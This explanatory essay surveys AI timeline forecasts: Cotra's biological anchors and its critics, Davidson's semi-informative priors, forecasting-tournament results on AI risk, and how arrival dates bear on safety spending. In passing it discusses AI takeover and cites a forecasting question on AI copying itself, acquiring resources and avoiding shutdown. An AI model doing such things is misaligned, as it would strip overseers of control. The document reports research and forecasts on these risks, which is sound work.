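The third mistake is to assume a constant hazard for a thousand years. A forecaster who applied the starting rate of 5.8% every year would get a 45% chance of AGI in the first decade, close to the correct 40%. Over 50 years they would get 95% instead of 75%. They would put the chance of a thousand years without AGI at about one in 10²⁶, when by their own assumptions it is one in ten. If AGI is impossible, it is impossible in every year, so extending the forecast doesn't reduce that doubt.

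Even the 2% annual chance of finding a missing idea is doubtful over a thousand years, since it assumes that somebody is always looking. Suppose there were also a 0.1% chance each year of a catastrophe or ban that ended the research for good. In about one in 21 of the worlds that needed a missing idea, the research would then end before anyone found it, and the thousand-year probability would drop from 90% to about 88%.

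### Biological anchors

The best-known attempt to turn these limits into probabilities using real quantities is Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), written at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Cotra forecast "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She estimated how much compute it would take to train such an AI with 2020 algorithms, and when someone could afford it.

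For most of her hypotheses she used the formula

training compute = F × H × KP^α

F is the number of operations the model performs while processing as much information as a person takes in during one second. Cotra put it at about 10¹⁶, ten times her estimate for the brain. P is the number of parameters, around 3 × 10¹⁴. KP^α is the number of training examples needed, which grows a little more slowly than P. H is the "effective horizon", roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change improved the model or made it worse. This might be a second for predicting the next word and years for running a company. Cotra considered H her largest source of uncertainty.

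She set up six hypotheses and gave some weight to the possibility that all of them were too low. The table combines her weights with the typical compute figures in Epoch AI's summary of her report.

| Hypothesis | What sets the compute | Typical FLOP | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lifetime | What a brain does from birth to age 32, adjusted upwards | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network, feedback within seconds or minutes | 10³² | 20% |
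| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network, feedback within hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | A brain-sized network, feedback over weeks or years | 10³⁷ | 15% |
| Evolution | What all animals' nervous systems have done since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than evolution used | – | 10% |

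For the evolution figure, Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ animals were alive at any time and that each performed about as many operations as a nematode worm, or 10,000 a second. Over roughly 10¹⁶ seconds, this comes to 10⁴¹ operations, which is within the range that Shulman and Bostrom had calculated by other means.

Cotra also adjusted her probabilities because transformative AI didn't exist yet, like the forecaster in the example after ten years. DeepMind's AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, had used about 10²³ FLOP and cost around a million dollars. If that much compute had been enough, she reasoned, some company would already have trained a transformative model. She ruled out anything below 10²³ FLOP and lowered the probability of anything between 10²³ and 10²⁷. This removed about 30% of the probability from the lifetime hypothesis, 10% from the short-horizon one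 and very little from the rest.

To convert her compute estimates into dates, she projected the price of chips, the efficiency of algorithms and the amount developers would pay. Epoch AI summarizes her results as about an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100.

The remaining 22% is the probability that transformative AI does not arrive by 2100. Nearly half of it comes from the last row of the table, because Cotra assumed that if AI needed more compute than evolution had used, it would not arrive this century. She called this assumption somewhat conservative. The rest consists mostly of cases in which the compute was still too expensive in 2100. Her model does not cover later centuries, so the 22% is not an estimate of the chance that transformative AI never comes.

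### What went wrong with the anchors

The blogger Scott Alexander argues in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026) that Cotra's median of about 2050 now looks some twenty years too late. He finds that most of her report has held up well. Progress did come from building larger data centres, and Cotra was close on both spending and the price of compute. Her main error was estimating algorithmic progress at about 30% a year, when the actual figure was about 200%.

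Cotra's estimate rested mostly on a single paper about labelling the ImageNet photographs, which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet's 2012 performance fell 44-fold in seven years, halving about every 16 months. She assumed a slower rate for transformative AI because she suspected that progress was faster on such a narrow task. But later research showed that algorithms improve much faster at the frontier, where there is more left to gain, than on tasks that are already easy. Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

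According to Epoch AI, Cotra expected spending to double every two years after 2025, prices to halve every two and a half, and algorithms to become twice as efficient every two to three. Together, these rates multiply effective compute roughly 2.5-fold a year, so each tenfold increase takes about 2.6 years. If algorithms instead became three times as efficient each year, a tenfold increase would take about 1.3 years, halving the whole wait. Alexander describes a similar exercise by John Crox, who put measured growth rates into a 2023 successor to Cotra's model and found that the expected date moved from 2043 to 2030.

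Averaging over hypotheses didn't correct this error in Cotra's model, because all her hypotheses shared it. They differed by 13 powers of ten on how much compute AI would need, but she used fixed values for how quickly algorithms and prices would improve. Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, whom Alexander quotes, noticed this years ago and concluded that the model was overconfident. The model gave less than a 10% chance that AI would arrive as early as people now typically forecast. The toy example above has the same weakness, because changing the weights won't correct the 2% a year assumed for a missing idea if that figure is wrong.

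A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suggests that social pressure had largely determined Cotra's forecast in advance, and that if she had used a better figure for algorithmic progress, she would have adjusted something else until the result sounded reasonable again. Alexander replies that hardly any research on algorithmic progress existed in 2020, so she had little room to choose. The commenter points out that Cotra shortened her forecast in 2022 by changing about five other things, which suggests that the model left plenty of room for adjustment. Neither point settles what happened, but anyone who chooses weights by intuition is open to the same suspicion.

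Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422* reports a technical weakness that another reader, David Schneider-Joseph, found in Cotra's method. Cotra had judged how far AI lagged behind the brain by comparing other machines with their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. These comparisons would have given nearly the same answer in 2000 or 2040, so they provided little evidence about the algorithms of 2020.

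Yudkowsky objected that the model considered only one route to transformative AI. If the current approach wasn't going to succeed until the 2050s, he argued, people would probably find a better one before then. Additional routes do make an earlier date more likely. Unlike rival hypotheses, which must share the available probability because only one is true, separate routes can all be open at once, so their yearly chances of success nearly add up. Two independent routes with a 2% chance each year give almost 4% together. Alexander notes that the new approach hasn't appeared and the current one produced results faster, but Yudkowsky was right that the date would be earlier.

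Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, accepts most of the specific criticisms he has heard of the method but still finds it useful. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he uses it to set rough limits on the date, which seems the fairest use of it. Newer models still use a compute target but no longer derive it from biology. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) forecast when AI will replace a leading company's programmers. They set the target from the length of the tasks AI can do, how much it speeds up programmers, or revenue. They admit it is unclear what task length would be enough, or whether any finite length would be.

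### Semi-informative priors

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Tom Davidson (2021) tried to forecast AGI without any view about how it might work. He imagines someone isolated since 1956, when AI research began, who has received only annual figures on the number of researchers, the compute they use and whether AGI exists yet, and asks what that person should expect. By AGI he means programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money.

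The starting point is a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. If every yearly chance of success from 0 to 100% seemed equally likely at first, then after n years without success, the chance of success in the next year is 1/(n + 2). By the end of 2020, AI researchers had gone 64 years without AGI, so the rule gives a 1/66 chance of AGI in the next year and a 20% chance by 2036.

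Davidson rejects this answer because the same rule gives a 50% chance of AGI in 1956, the first year of research, when there had been no failures. He therefore replaces the 2 with a much larger number, X, so that the chance of success is 1/X in the first year and 1/(n + X) after n failures. This also makes the chance of success within the first X years about 50%. He chooses X by looking at how long other ambitious technologies took once a serious scientific field was trying to build them, and at how often any technology has transformed work and society. He favours values between 100 and 1,000. With X at 300, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 4%.

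This rule is also an average over hypotheses. The worked example has three possible hazard rates, while Davidson's rule covers every rate between 0 and 100% and favours low ones. Because the rule averages over these rates, the yearly chance falls with each failure. With X at 300, the chance of AGI in 2021 was 1/364. If that rate stayed constant, the chance of AGI within a thousand years would be 94%. Under Davidson's rule it is 73%.

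Counting years ignores how enormously the field has grown. Davidson therefore also counts each 1% increase in total research effort, or in the compute used for the largest AI systems, as one attempt. Both were growing quickly, so many attempts would fall within the next few years. The central estimate for 2036 rises from 4% to 8% when attempts are measured by research effort, and to 15% when they are measured by compute.

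He then combines these versions as in the worked example. In his central case, he gives each of the three counting methods a weight of 30% and reserves 10% for AGI being impossible, then adjusts the weights for the lack of AGI so far. This gives an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and a 20% chance by 2100. With other inputs he finds plausible, the chance ranges from 1% to 18% by 2036 and from 5% to 35% by 2100. He chose the weights by intuition and invites readers to try their own.

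He also concludes that AI's long history of disappointment is only weak evidence against AGI arriving soon. With X at 300, a person in 1956 would have seen an 82% chance of no AGI by the end of 2020, so its absence is hardly a surprise. If that person had put 10% of the weight on AGI being impossible and the rest on counting years, the lack of AGI would have raised the 10% only to about 12%. So anyone who puts the chance of AGI by 2036 much below 5% needs another reason, such as a belief that the problem always looked likely to take many centuries.

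Davidson's estimate of 20% by 2100 and Cotra's of 78% came from the same organisation less than a year apart. The two reports define their targets differently, but the larger reason for the gap is that Davidson left out what AI systems can do and how much compute they might need. He meant his figures as a starting point for people to revise using that evidence. His 8% by 2036 is the estimate of an imagined person in isolation who doesn't know that machines now write software and prove theorems, so it is not a sensible forecast for anyone who does.

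### Can a thousand-year probability mean anything?

A forecast for next year can quickly prove wrong. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast was that METR's time horizon would reach 24 hours by December. By early March, one model had reached an estimated 12 hours, up from about five, and Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecasts already felt much too conservative. But nobody alive today will learn whether 90% was a good forecast for the year 3026, so critics can reasonably ask whether such a number means anything.

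According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions, but researchers still have to learn how that skill declines on other kinds of questions. A question about the next thousand years is very different from an ordinary one, so a good record on short-term questions doesn't show that a forecaster can answer it accurately.

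Waiting wouldn't test the number soon either. In the worked example, a lasting limit would become the most likely explanation only after 69 years without AGI. AGI arriving before then would prove there was no lasting limit, but as long as it hadn't arrived, people would still be arguing about whether they had merely missed an idea.

Davidson replies that his probabilities are reasonable degrees of belief, not objective chances. People can still check whether such beliefs are consistent and whether the reasons behind them are good. For example, someone who accepts that brains are physical, that machines can do whatever brains do and that people will never stop trying can't consistently give AGI only a 10% chance of ever arriving. The thousand-year figure in the example is almost entirely a judgement about whether a lasting limit exists, and people can already examine the arguments for one.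 Van Rooij and colleagues' proof might have justified giving a lasting limit a lot of weight, but after Guerzhoy's objection it justifies very little.

The thousand-year figure is therefore meaningful but not precise. If a forecaster could defend any weight from 2% to 30% for a lasting limit, the thousand-year figure could be anywhere from 70% to 98%, while the ten-year figure would range only from 31% to 43%. It is reasonable to distrust anyone who states the thousand-year figure to the nearest per cent.

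A forecast without a number still involves a judgement, however. Astral Codex Ten uses the name "Safe Uncertainty Fallacy" for the inference that because a model might be wrong, everything will be fine. Cotra's model was wrong, and its error made AI look further away than it was. Someone who thinks that nobody can know anything about the year 3026 should be just as reluctant to say that AI will never become dangerous, since that means a probability of zero for every year, including 3026.

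## What forecasters expect by 2030, by 2100 and over a thousand years

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 22 people about the danger from AI in this century and over the next thousand years. Half of them doubted that the danger was large, and half were worried. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports that the doubtful group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12%, while the worried group put it at 20%. Their estimates of the chance of severe harm from AI within the next thousand years were closer, at 30% for the doubtful group and 40% for the worried group.

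### Eight weeks of argument

Nine of the eleven sceptics were superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting events a year or two ahead. The other two were experts. All eleven had put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 below 1%. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the field well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, recommended some of them.

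For eight weeks the two groups read background material, argued on a forum and made forecasts. Every two weeks each participant had a video call with a member of the other group, and each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

An existential catastrophe meant extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below one million or world output below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. The sceptics' median probability of such a catastrophe rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%, but three of the six who lowered their forecasts cited policymakers' response as the reason. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap, because members of each group could summarise the other group's arguments well.

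### What news by 2030 would change

The participants also looked for questions whose answers, due by 2030, would bring the two groups closer together. The best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down "in the wild".

In one typical pair, the sceptic put the probability of existential catastrophe at 0.2% and the concerned participant put it at 22.9%. If evaluators found these abilities, the concerned participant would go up to 30.5% and the sceptic would hardly move, so they would disagree more. If evaluators didn't find them, the concerned participant would drop to 19.4%. Rosenberg and colleagues weighted these outcomes by how likely the pair thought they were, and calculated that learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap.

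Questions about whether AI would write code or solve new mathematical problems by 2030 were even less useful, because the median sceptic expected the answers to make no difference to their estimate of the risk. By that standard, the mathematical results of 2026 shouldn't have raised that estimate. Evidence that a near-term limit has loosened can change when forecasters expect AI to become capable without changing how much harm they expect it to do.

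The two groups largely agreed about how capable AI would become. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group an 88% chance, that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. That leaves a 10% and a 12% chance that such AI won't exist by then. A lasting limit would have to prevent it until at least 2100, so to be consistent, the sceptics can give such a limit at most a 10% chance and the concerned group at most 12%. Some of that 10% or 12% presumably covers temporary limits that last until the end of the century.

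### Later danger or wider harms?

The sceptics' answers about this century and the next thousand years look hard to reconcile. Suppose that the danger were the same every year. A 30% risk over a thousand years leaves a 70% chance of avoiding it, so the chance of avoiding it for the 77 years from 2023 to 2100 would be

0.7^(77/1000) = 0.973

The risk by 2100 would then be 2.7%, more than twenty times the 0.12% the sceptics gave. They either expected the danger to come later or had other harms in mind when they answered the thousand-year question.

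That question was broader, counting extinction, a fall in population to below half the 2023 level, and a fall in human well-being to below 4 out of 10. Well-being means people's ratings of their own lives in the median country, which were about 5.7 in 2020–2022. The institute also asked about the same harms in three separate periods. The table adds the yearly hazard rate each answer implies if people have avoided these harms until then.

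| Period | Sceptics | Yearly rate | Concerned | Yearly rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 0.10% | 35% | 0.56% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 0.14% | 3% | 0.05% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 0.035% | 1% | 0.002% |

(The sceptics' figures add up to almost 40% instead of 30% because each is the median of a separate set of answers.)

The wider harms explain most of the discrepancy. The sceptics gave these harms a 7.6% chance by 2100, nearly three times what a constant yearly risk would produce. Including them raises the sceptics' estimate for this century about sixtyfold, while moving the end date from 2100 to 3023 raises it only fourfold. The sceptics' yearly risk peaks in the 22nd century and then falls by three quarters, although they did spread the risk more evenly over time than the concerned group, as Rosenberg and colleagues say.

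The sceptics thought a collapse in well-being by 2100 was more likely than mass death. Their medians for extinction, whether people or AI caused it, add up to about 0.06%, and they gave 1% to a halving of the population. They gave 4% to a collapse in well-being because people used AI to do great harm, for example by creating a global surveillance state, and 2.5% to a similar collapse that nobody intended. The concerned group gave 2% to a collapse caused by deliberate harm but more than 15% in total to extinction. So although the two groups gave similar figures over a thousand years, they feared quite different outcomes this century. The institute didn't ask which harms they expected after 2100.

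These are the medians of two groups of about eleven people, whom the institute chose because they disagreed. They help show how a person's views on different time horizons fit together, but not what forecasters in general believe.

### From 2100 to 2450

Timing divided the two groups much more when the institute asked when AI would displace humans as the main force that determines the future. The concerned group's median was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Three of the eleven sceptics answered "never".

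The typical sceptic expected AI to outdo people at most intellectual work by 2100 but not to take over for another 350 years. The sceptics argued that the tasks AI still couldn't do might be important, as they have been for self-driving cars, and that robots would lag behind. AI might also run out of relevant training data. Two sceptics said they would change their views on AI progress if AI could learn from sensory data as people do.

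These limits are temporary, and nothing in their history suggests that they would last 350 years. The sceptics' other explanation fits such a long delay better. They gave a 20% chance that by 2100 powerful AI would exist but not be widely used, because it cost too much or people had decided against it. The concerned group gave this a 4% chance. People could refuse for centuries to hand power to AI, though each generation would have to make that choice again. The sceptics also thought that AI might remain a tool under human control, in which case no limit on its abilities would be needed.

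### The tournament of 2022

The institute had recruited the sceptics from its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts between June and October 2022. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these medians:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
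| The same by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
| The same by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

The superforecasters' risk per year rises roughly thirtyfold after 2030 and then changes little for the rest of the century. That is what one would expect from people who thought near-term limits would keep AI fairly harmless for about a decade. (The 90% chance of powerful AI by 2100 comes from the later study of 22 people, although 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* presents it alongside the tournament's results.)

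Nobody can check a forecast about 2100 in time to reward its accuracy, so for years after 2030 the institute rewarded people who correctly predicted what the other participants would say. Those who did this best gave lower estimates of risk than the rest, which might mean that low forecasts are more accurate. But superforecasters are a small community who have often discussed forecasts together, so they may have predicted the answers well because they already knew one another's opinions.

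The tournament's short-term questions included when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In 2022, the superforecasters expected this to happen in 2035, and the experts expected it in 2030. A Google DeepMind system reached the gold-medal standard in 2025 with 35 points out of 42, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026).

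Correcting an error of this size should bring forward their dates for AGI, but it would change their estimates of extinction less than one might expect. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that AGI had arrived by 2070. The superforecasters who replied raised their median for extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, still half of what the experts gave without that assumption, and gave 3% for extinction by 2200. Timing therefore affects their estimates of extinction, although the wider harms account for most of the discrepancy in the smaller study.

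### A panel that keeps falling behind

The institute now runs a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. At the panel's launch, *Introducing LEAP* reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of slow progress. A reader who checked the underlying report argued that these figures misstated the experts' answers, so they are weak evidence.

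The panel gave clearer forecasts of AGI in April and May 2026, published in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Here AGI means a system that beats nine out of ten professionals at 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the experts' median year for it was 2050, and the superforecasters' was 2047.

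The date of 2050 leaves out the futures in which AGI doesn't arrive this century. Multiplying the experts' figures by the 80% chance that it does arrive gives roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the chance reaches 50% between 2050 and 2065. Because this definition of AGI includes a cost condition, a chip shortage could delay AGI even if a laboratory already had an equally capable but more expensive system, which could still be dangerous.

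The panel has tended to underestimate short-term progress. In the same survey, the median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would complete 3.4-hour software tasks 80% of the time. METR had already measured 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed. Benjamin Todd, who sits on the panel, checked several of its predictions in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel's predictions. It scored 94% by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of the year, but the companies had reached $100 billion by July.

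Todd finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. But most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have a large effect on economic output or employment. These results are good evidence that forecasters overestimated the obstacles to progress in 2025 and 2026, but much weaker evidence about the 2030s, when compute will probably grow more slowly.

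### Every task and every job

Surveys of AI researchers reach many more people, but their results depend heavily on the wording. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) covered 2,778 researchers, whose median date for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers was 2047. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that their median date for machines that could fully take over every occupation was about 69 years later.

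An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every job. Perhaps the word "occupation" makes people think of the jobs that machines will take over last. Changing the wording moved the forecast date by more than most of the near-term limits would.

The dates also depend on how analysts process the answers. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that each researcher gives only three pairs of years and probabilities. The analysts fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves, so a date in the next century may depend a good deal on the shape of curve they chose.

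Researchers' median forecast for when AI could do "every task" went from 38 years away in 2022 (2060) to 24 years away in 2023, so they were not just giving the same number of years each time. The 2023 answer on its own fits critics' long-held suspicion that experts place AGI 15 to 25 years ahead whenever anyone asks.

More than 1,000 researchers answered the next survey, in December 2024. According to Todd, their median date for AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. In another survey in 2025, a quarter of the experts put the chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040 at 30% or less. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI's solution to one of these problems, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations for the flow of fluids.

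Neither these surveys nor the AAAI survey on scaling distinguishes researchers who expect AGI in 2200 from those who think it impossible, so they provide little evidence about lasting limits.

### The forecasts of November 2026

The shortest forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. In their 10 November *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. They mean AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

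The group had already shortened its forecasts earlier in the year. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median for AI that could replace a company's programmers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland and colleagues shortened their forecasts only slightly. They changed them in November mainly because of METR's estimate of how much faster Anthropic was making progress. They calculated that AI assistance was speeding up progress 1.7-fold, which even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of happening by then.

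They checked this against several simple extrapolations, most of which gave dates in the second half of 2027. One, based on AI company staff's estimates of how much AI speeds up their work, gave mid-2028. But the methods share much of the same evidence, and METR's estimate is quite uncertain. The group has also overestimated the pace of progress, whereas the institute's panel underestimated it. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo found that the quantities they had predicted were growing at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to 75%.

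In Croxton's (2026) story *'I was seriously wrong'*, the forecasting group Sentinel also moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Central date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |
| Sentinel, November 2026 | Superhuman AI | About 2028 |
| Institute's experts, spring 2026 | AGI, as the panel defines it | 2050, if before 2100 |
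| AI researchers, 2023 | Every task | 2047 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Every occupation | About 2116 |

The forecasts differ partly because they concern different milestones and partly because they were made at different times. The institute's panel answered six months before METR published its estimate. The remaining differences largely reflect disagreement about near-term limits. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026), Larsen, Lifland and Westover consider it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough to become superhuman AI researchers through further training. If they are right, a shortage of text can no longer delay that step. However, the AI Futures Project assumes that nobody deliberately slows progress, although its members are campaigning for a slowdown.

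Their forecast can soon be checked. If AI surpasses top experts at virtually everything before 2028, there is no lasting limit below that level. If it doesn't, the forecasters will have underestimated some obstacle, but the delay will be almost no evidence of whether that obstacle is permanent.

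## What a delay of decades changes for decisions made now

If the more cautious forecasters are right and dangerous AI is still decades away, whether anyone needs to act now depends on how long preparation takes as well as on when the danger arrives.

### Mars and the aliens

In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu, made the best-known case for waiting. He imagined somebody asking how people today could fail to care about colonists dying of pollution on an overcrowded Mars centuries from now. His answer, which the LessWrong post *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* quotes, was that working on the problem now isn't productive. He said AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, but "I don't know how to productively work on that". A year later, according to Fortune (2016), he told a conference that he didn't object to committees studying the risk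 but didn't want to sit on one.

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell replies to Ng. He imagines a superior alien civilisation emailing humanity that it will arrive in 30 to 50 years and getting an automatic reply that humanity is out of the office. If astronomers found an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, people would not wait until 2068 to start work, he argues, because nobody could predict how long the work would take. He thinks AI developers are more like people who plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what anyone will breathe there.

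The latest safe time to start preparing for dangerous AI is its arrival date minus the time preparation takes. If it arrives in 2076, people can wait until 2061 if preparation takes 15 years, but should have started in 2016 if it takes 60. Russell's examples assume that preparation might take decades. Ng assumes that it will take much less time than remains, and that starting early would achieve nothing anyway.

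Ng's dates now look too late, since even the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's study expected AI to outdo people at most work by 2100. His doubt that early work on the problem could be productive holds up better, and Dario Amodei, who now calls for a slowdown, partly shares it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei argues that slowing AI made little sense in 2023 because models then couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well. He compares studying their alignment (how well an AI's aims match what its developers intended) to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

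But some preparation is slow and doesn't need advanced models. About ten years ago, at about the time Ng couldn't see anything useful to do, Allan Dafoe was trying to found the field of AI governance. The philosopher Toby Ord recalls in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* that when he met Dafoe then, he didn't know what "AI governance" meant. The field now has hundreds of practitioners, and governments want their help.

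### Weighing the dates

Nobody has to settle on one arrival date before acting. The value of an action is the sum, over all possible dates, of the probability of each date times the good the action does if that date is right:

V = Σ P(t) × G(t)

Here P(t) is the chance that dangerous AI arrives in period t, and G(t) is the good the action does in that case.

Suppose a government can afford only one of two projects. All the numbers in this example are invented. The urgent project protects today's AI models from theft. It does 10 units of good if dangerous AI arrives by the end of 2041, but only 2 if it arrives later, because most of the work will need redoing. The slow project builds an international inspectorate, which takes 15 years. It does no good if dangerous AI arrives by the end of 2041, and 12 units if it arrives later.

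| By end of 2041 | Later | Never | Urgent project | Slow project |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 20% | 10% | 7.4 | 2.4 |
| 45% | 45% | 10% | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| 25% | 65% | 10% | 3.8 | 7.8 |
| 15% | 35% | 50% | 2.2 | 4.2 |

With these values, the slow project is the better choice if dangerous AI is more likely to arrive after 2041 than before. Good evidence that a shortage of chips or ideas will last 15 years could therefore reverse the government's choice.

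If a lasting limit prevents dangerous AI, both projects are worthless, so the chance of such a limit doesn't help the government choose between them. For the same reason, the thousand-year forecasts have little bearing on which project to start this year. The chance of a lasting limit does matter when the government compares either project with something unrelated, such as building hospitals. Even then, someone who gives a lasting limit a 50% chance should value preparation at roughly half of what it would otherwise be worth, which may still be a lot.

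The result also depends on assuming that an unfinished project is useless. Nesov disputes this for research, because people could hand even a very incomplete research programme to the first AIs capable of doing research, which would otherwise rely more on their own judgement about what to study. If the slow project did 3 units of good when AI arrived early, it would be the better choice even if early arrival was up to 1.4 times as likely as late arrival.

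### A range of 3 to 100 years

In *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), Ord forecasts when there will be AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong aims and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median date is 2038, and his 80% range runs from 3 to 100 years.

Ord argues that well-informed people disagree too much for anyone to be confident of a narrow range, and that the best-known forecasters give wide ranges themselves. At the time, Kokotajlo's most likely year for AI that matched top experts at virtually all intellectual work was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance that it would arrive by then and a 10% chance that it would take more than about 25 years. His group has since shortened its forecasts a great deal. Ord still gave 2038 in a later interview with Robert Wiblin, though he couldn't rule out the next nine months.

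Ord warns governments not to use uncertainty as an excuse to believe whichever date they prefer. A mayor told that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year shouldn't plan as if it won't. Waiting for certainty is no better, because it probably won't come until the events have begun and only the crudest responses are left.

He recommends a mixed portfolio. Governments, universities and civil society should do more to prepare for early arrival, since that is when the world would be least ready. He thinks people who already work on AI safety may make the opposite mistake and neglect projects that take five years or more, such as founding a research field or training students.

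Ord's example is a book, which takes about five years to have much effect. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at one in five, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would have without that deadline. By the same reasoning, a project that took 15 years would finish after his median date and keep less than half its value. He guesses that when somebody's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it is still the best about half the time after allowing for the deadline.

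Long delays also change the world in which AI arrives. Ord points out that by 2035 other companies may lead the field, China may make its own advanced chips, and the core technology may be different. He therefore advises people to rely less on plans that suit only today's companies and politicians, and to avoid claims that would discredit them if nothing dramatic happened for ten years.

### Where effort counts most

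Many people in AI safety concentrate on scenarios where advanced AI arrives soon because they think their work matters most in them. Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill question this in Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026). They estimate how much good safety work would do if AI fully automated AI research by 2027, 2035 or 2045, setting aside how likely each date is.

They point out that preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the future that follows is a good one. To estimate how good it would be, Taylor multiplied her probabilities of avoiding extreme concentration of power, avoiding other catastrophes, putting people with good enough values in charge, and avoiding later failures of judgement or cooperation. For 2035, this gives

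0.80 × 0.96 × 0.65 × 0.55 = 0.27

Her figures for 2027 and 2045 are 0.21 and 0.14. The 2027 figure is lower mainly because a small group might seize power during a very rapid change, and the 2045 figure is lower mainly because authoritarian countries would have more influence. Reducing the risk of takeover by one percentage point in 2035 would therefore do as much good as reducing it by 1.3 points in 2027, or by 1.5 points using MacAskill's figures.

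Taylor and MacAskill conclude that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start now should probably still focus on early dates. Funders should focus more on 2035, because money takes time to spend well. People who want to improve the future in ways other than preventing AI takeover should think about 2045.

The estimates are rough, since Taylor and MacAskill call several of their inputs guesses and say that on another day they might have put 2027 ahead. Adjusting by a factor of 1.3 or 1.5 also affects the result less than the disagreement about probabilities does. Someone who shares the AI Futures Project's forecast will give 2027 far more weight than someone who sides with the Forecasting Research Institute's experts.

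A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Broad Timelines* accepts many of Ord's points but thinks most people should still focus on early arrival. The commenter gives a 25% chance that AI will fully automate AI research within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five. The commenter also argues that early arrival is more dangerous, and that it is easier to plan for because less will have changed. Work aimed at early arrival, the commenter adds, tends to remain useful if AI comes later, more so than work aimed at late arrival would be if AI came early.

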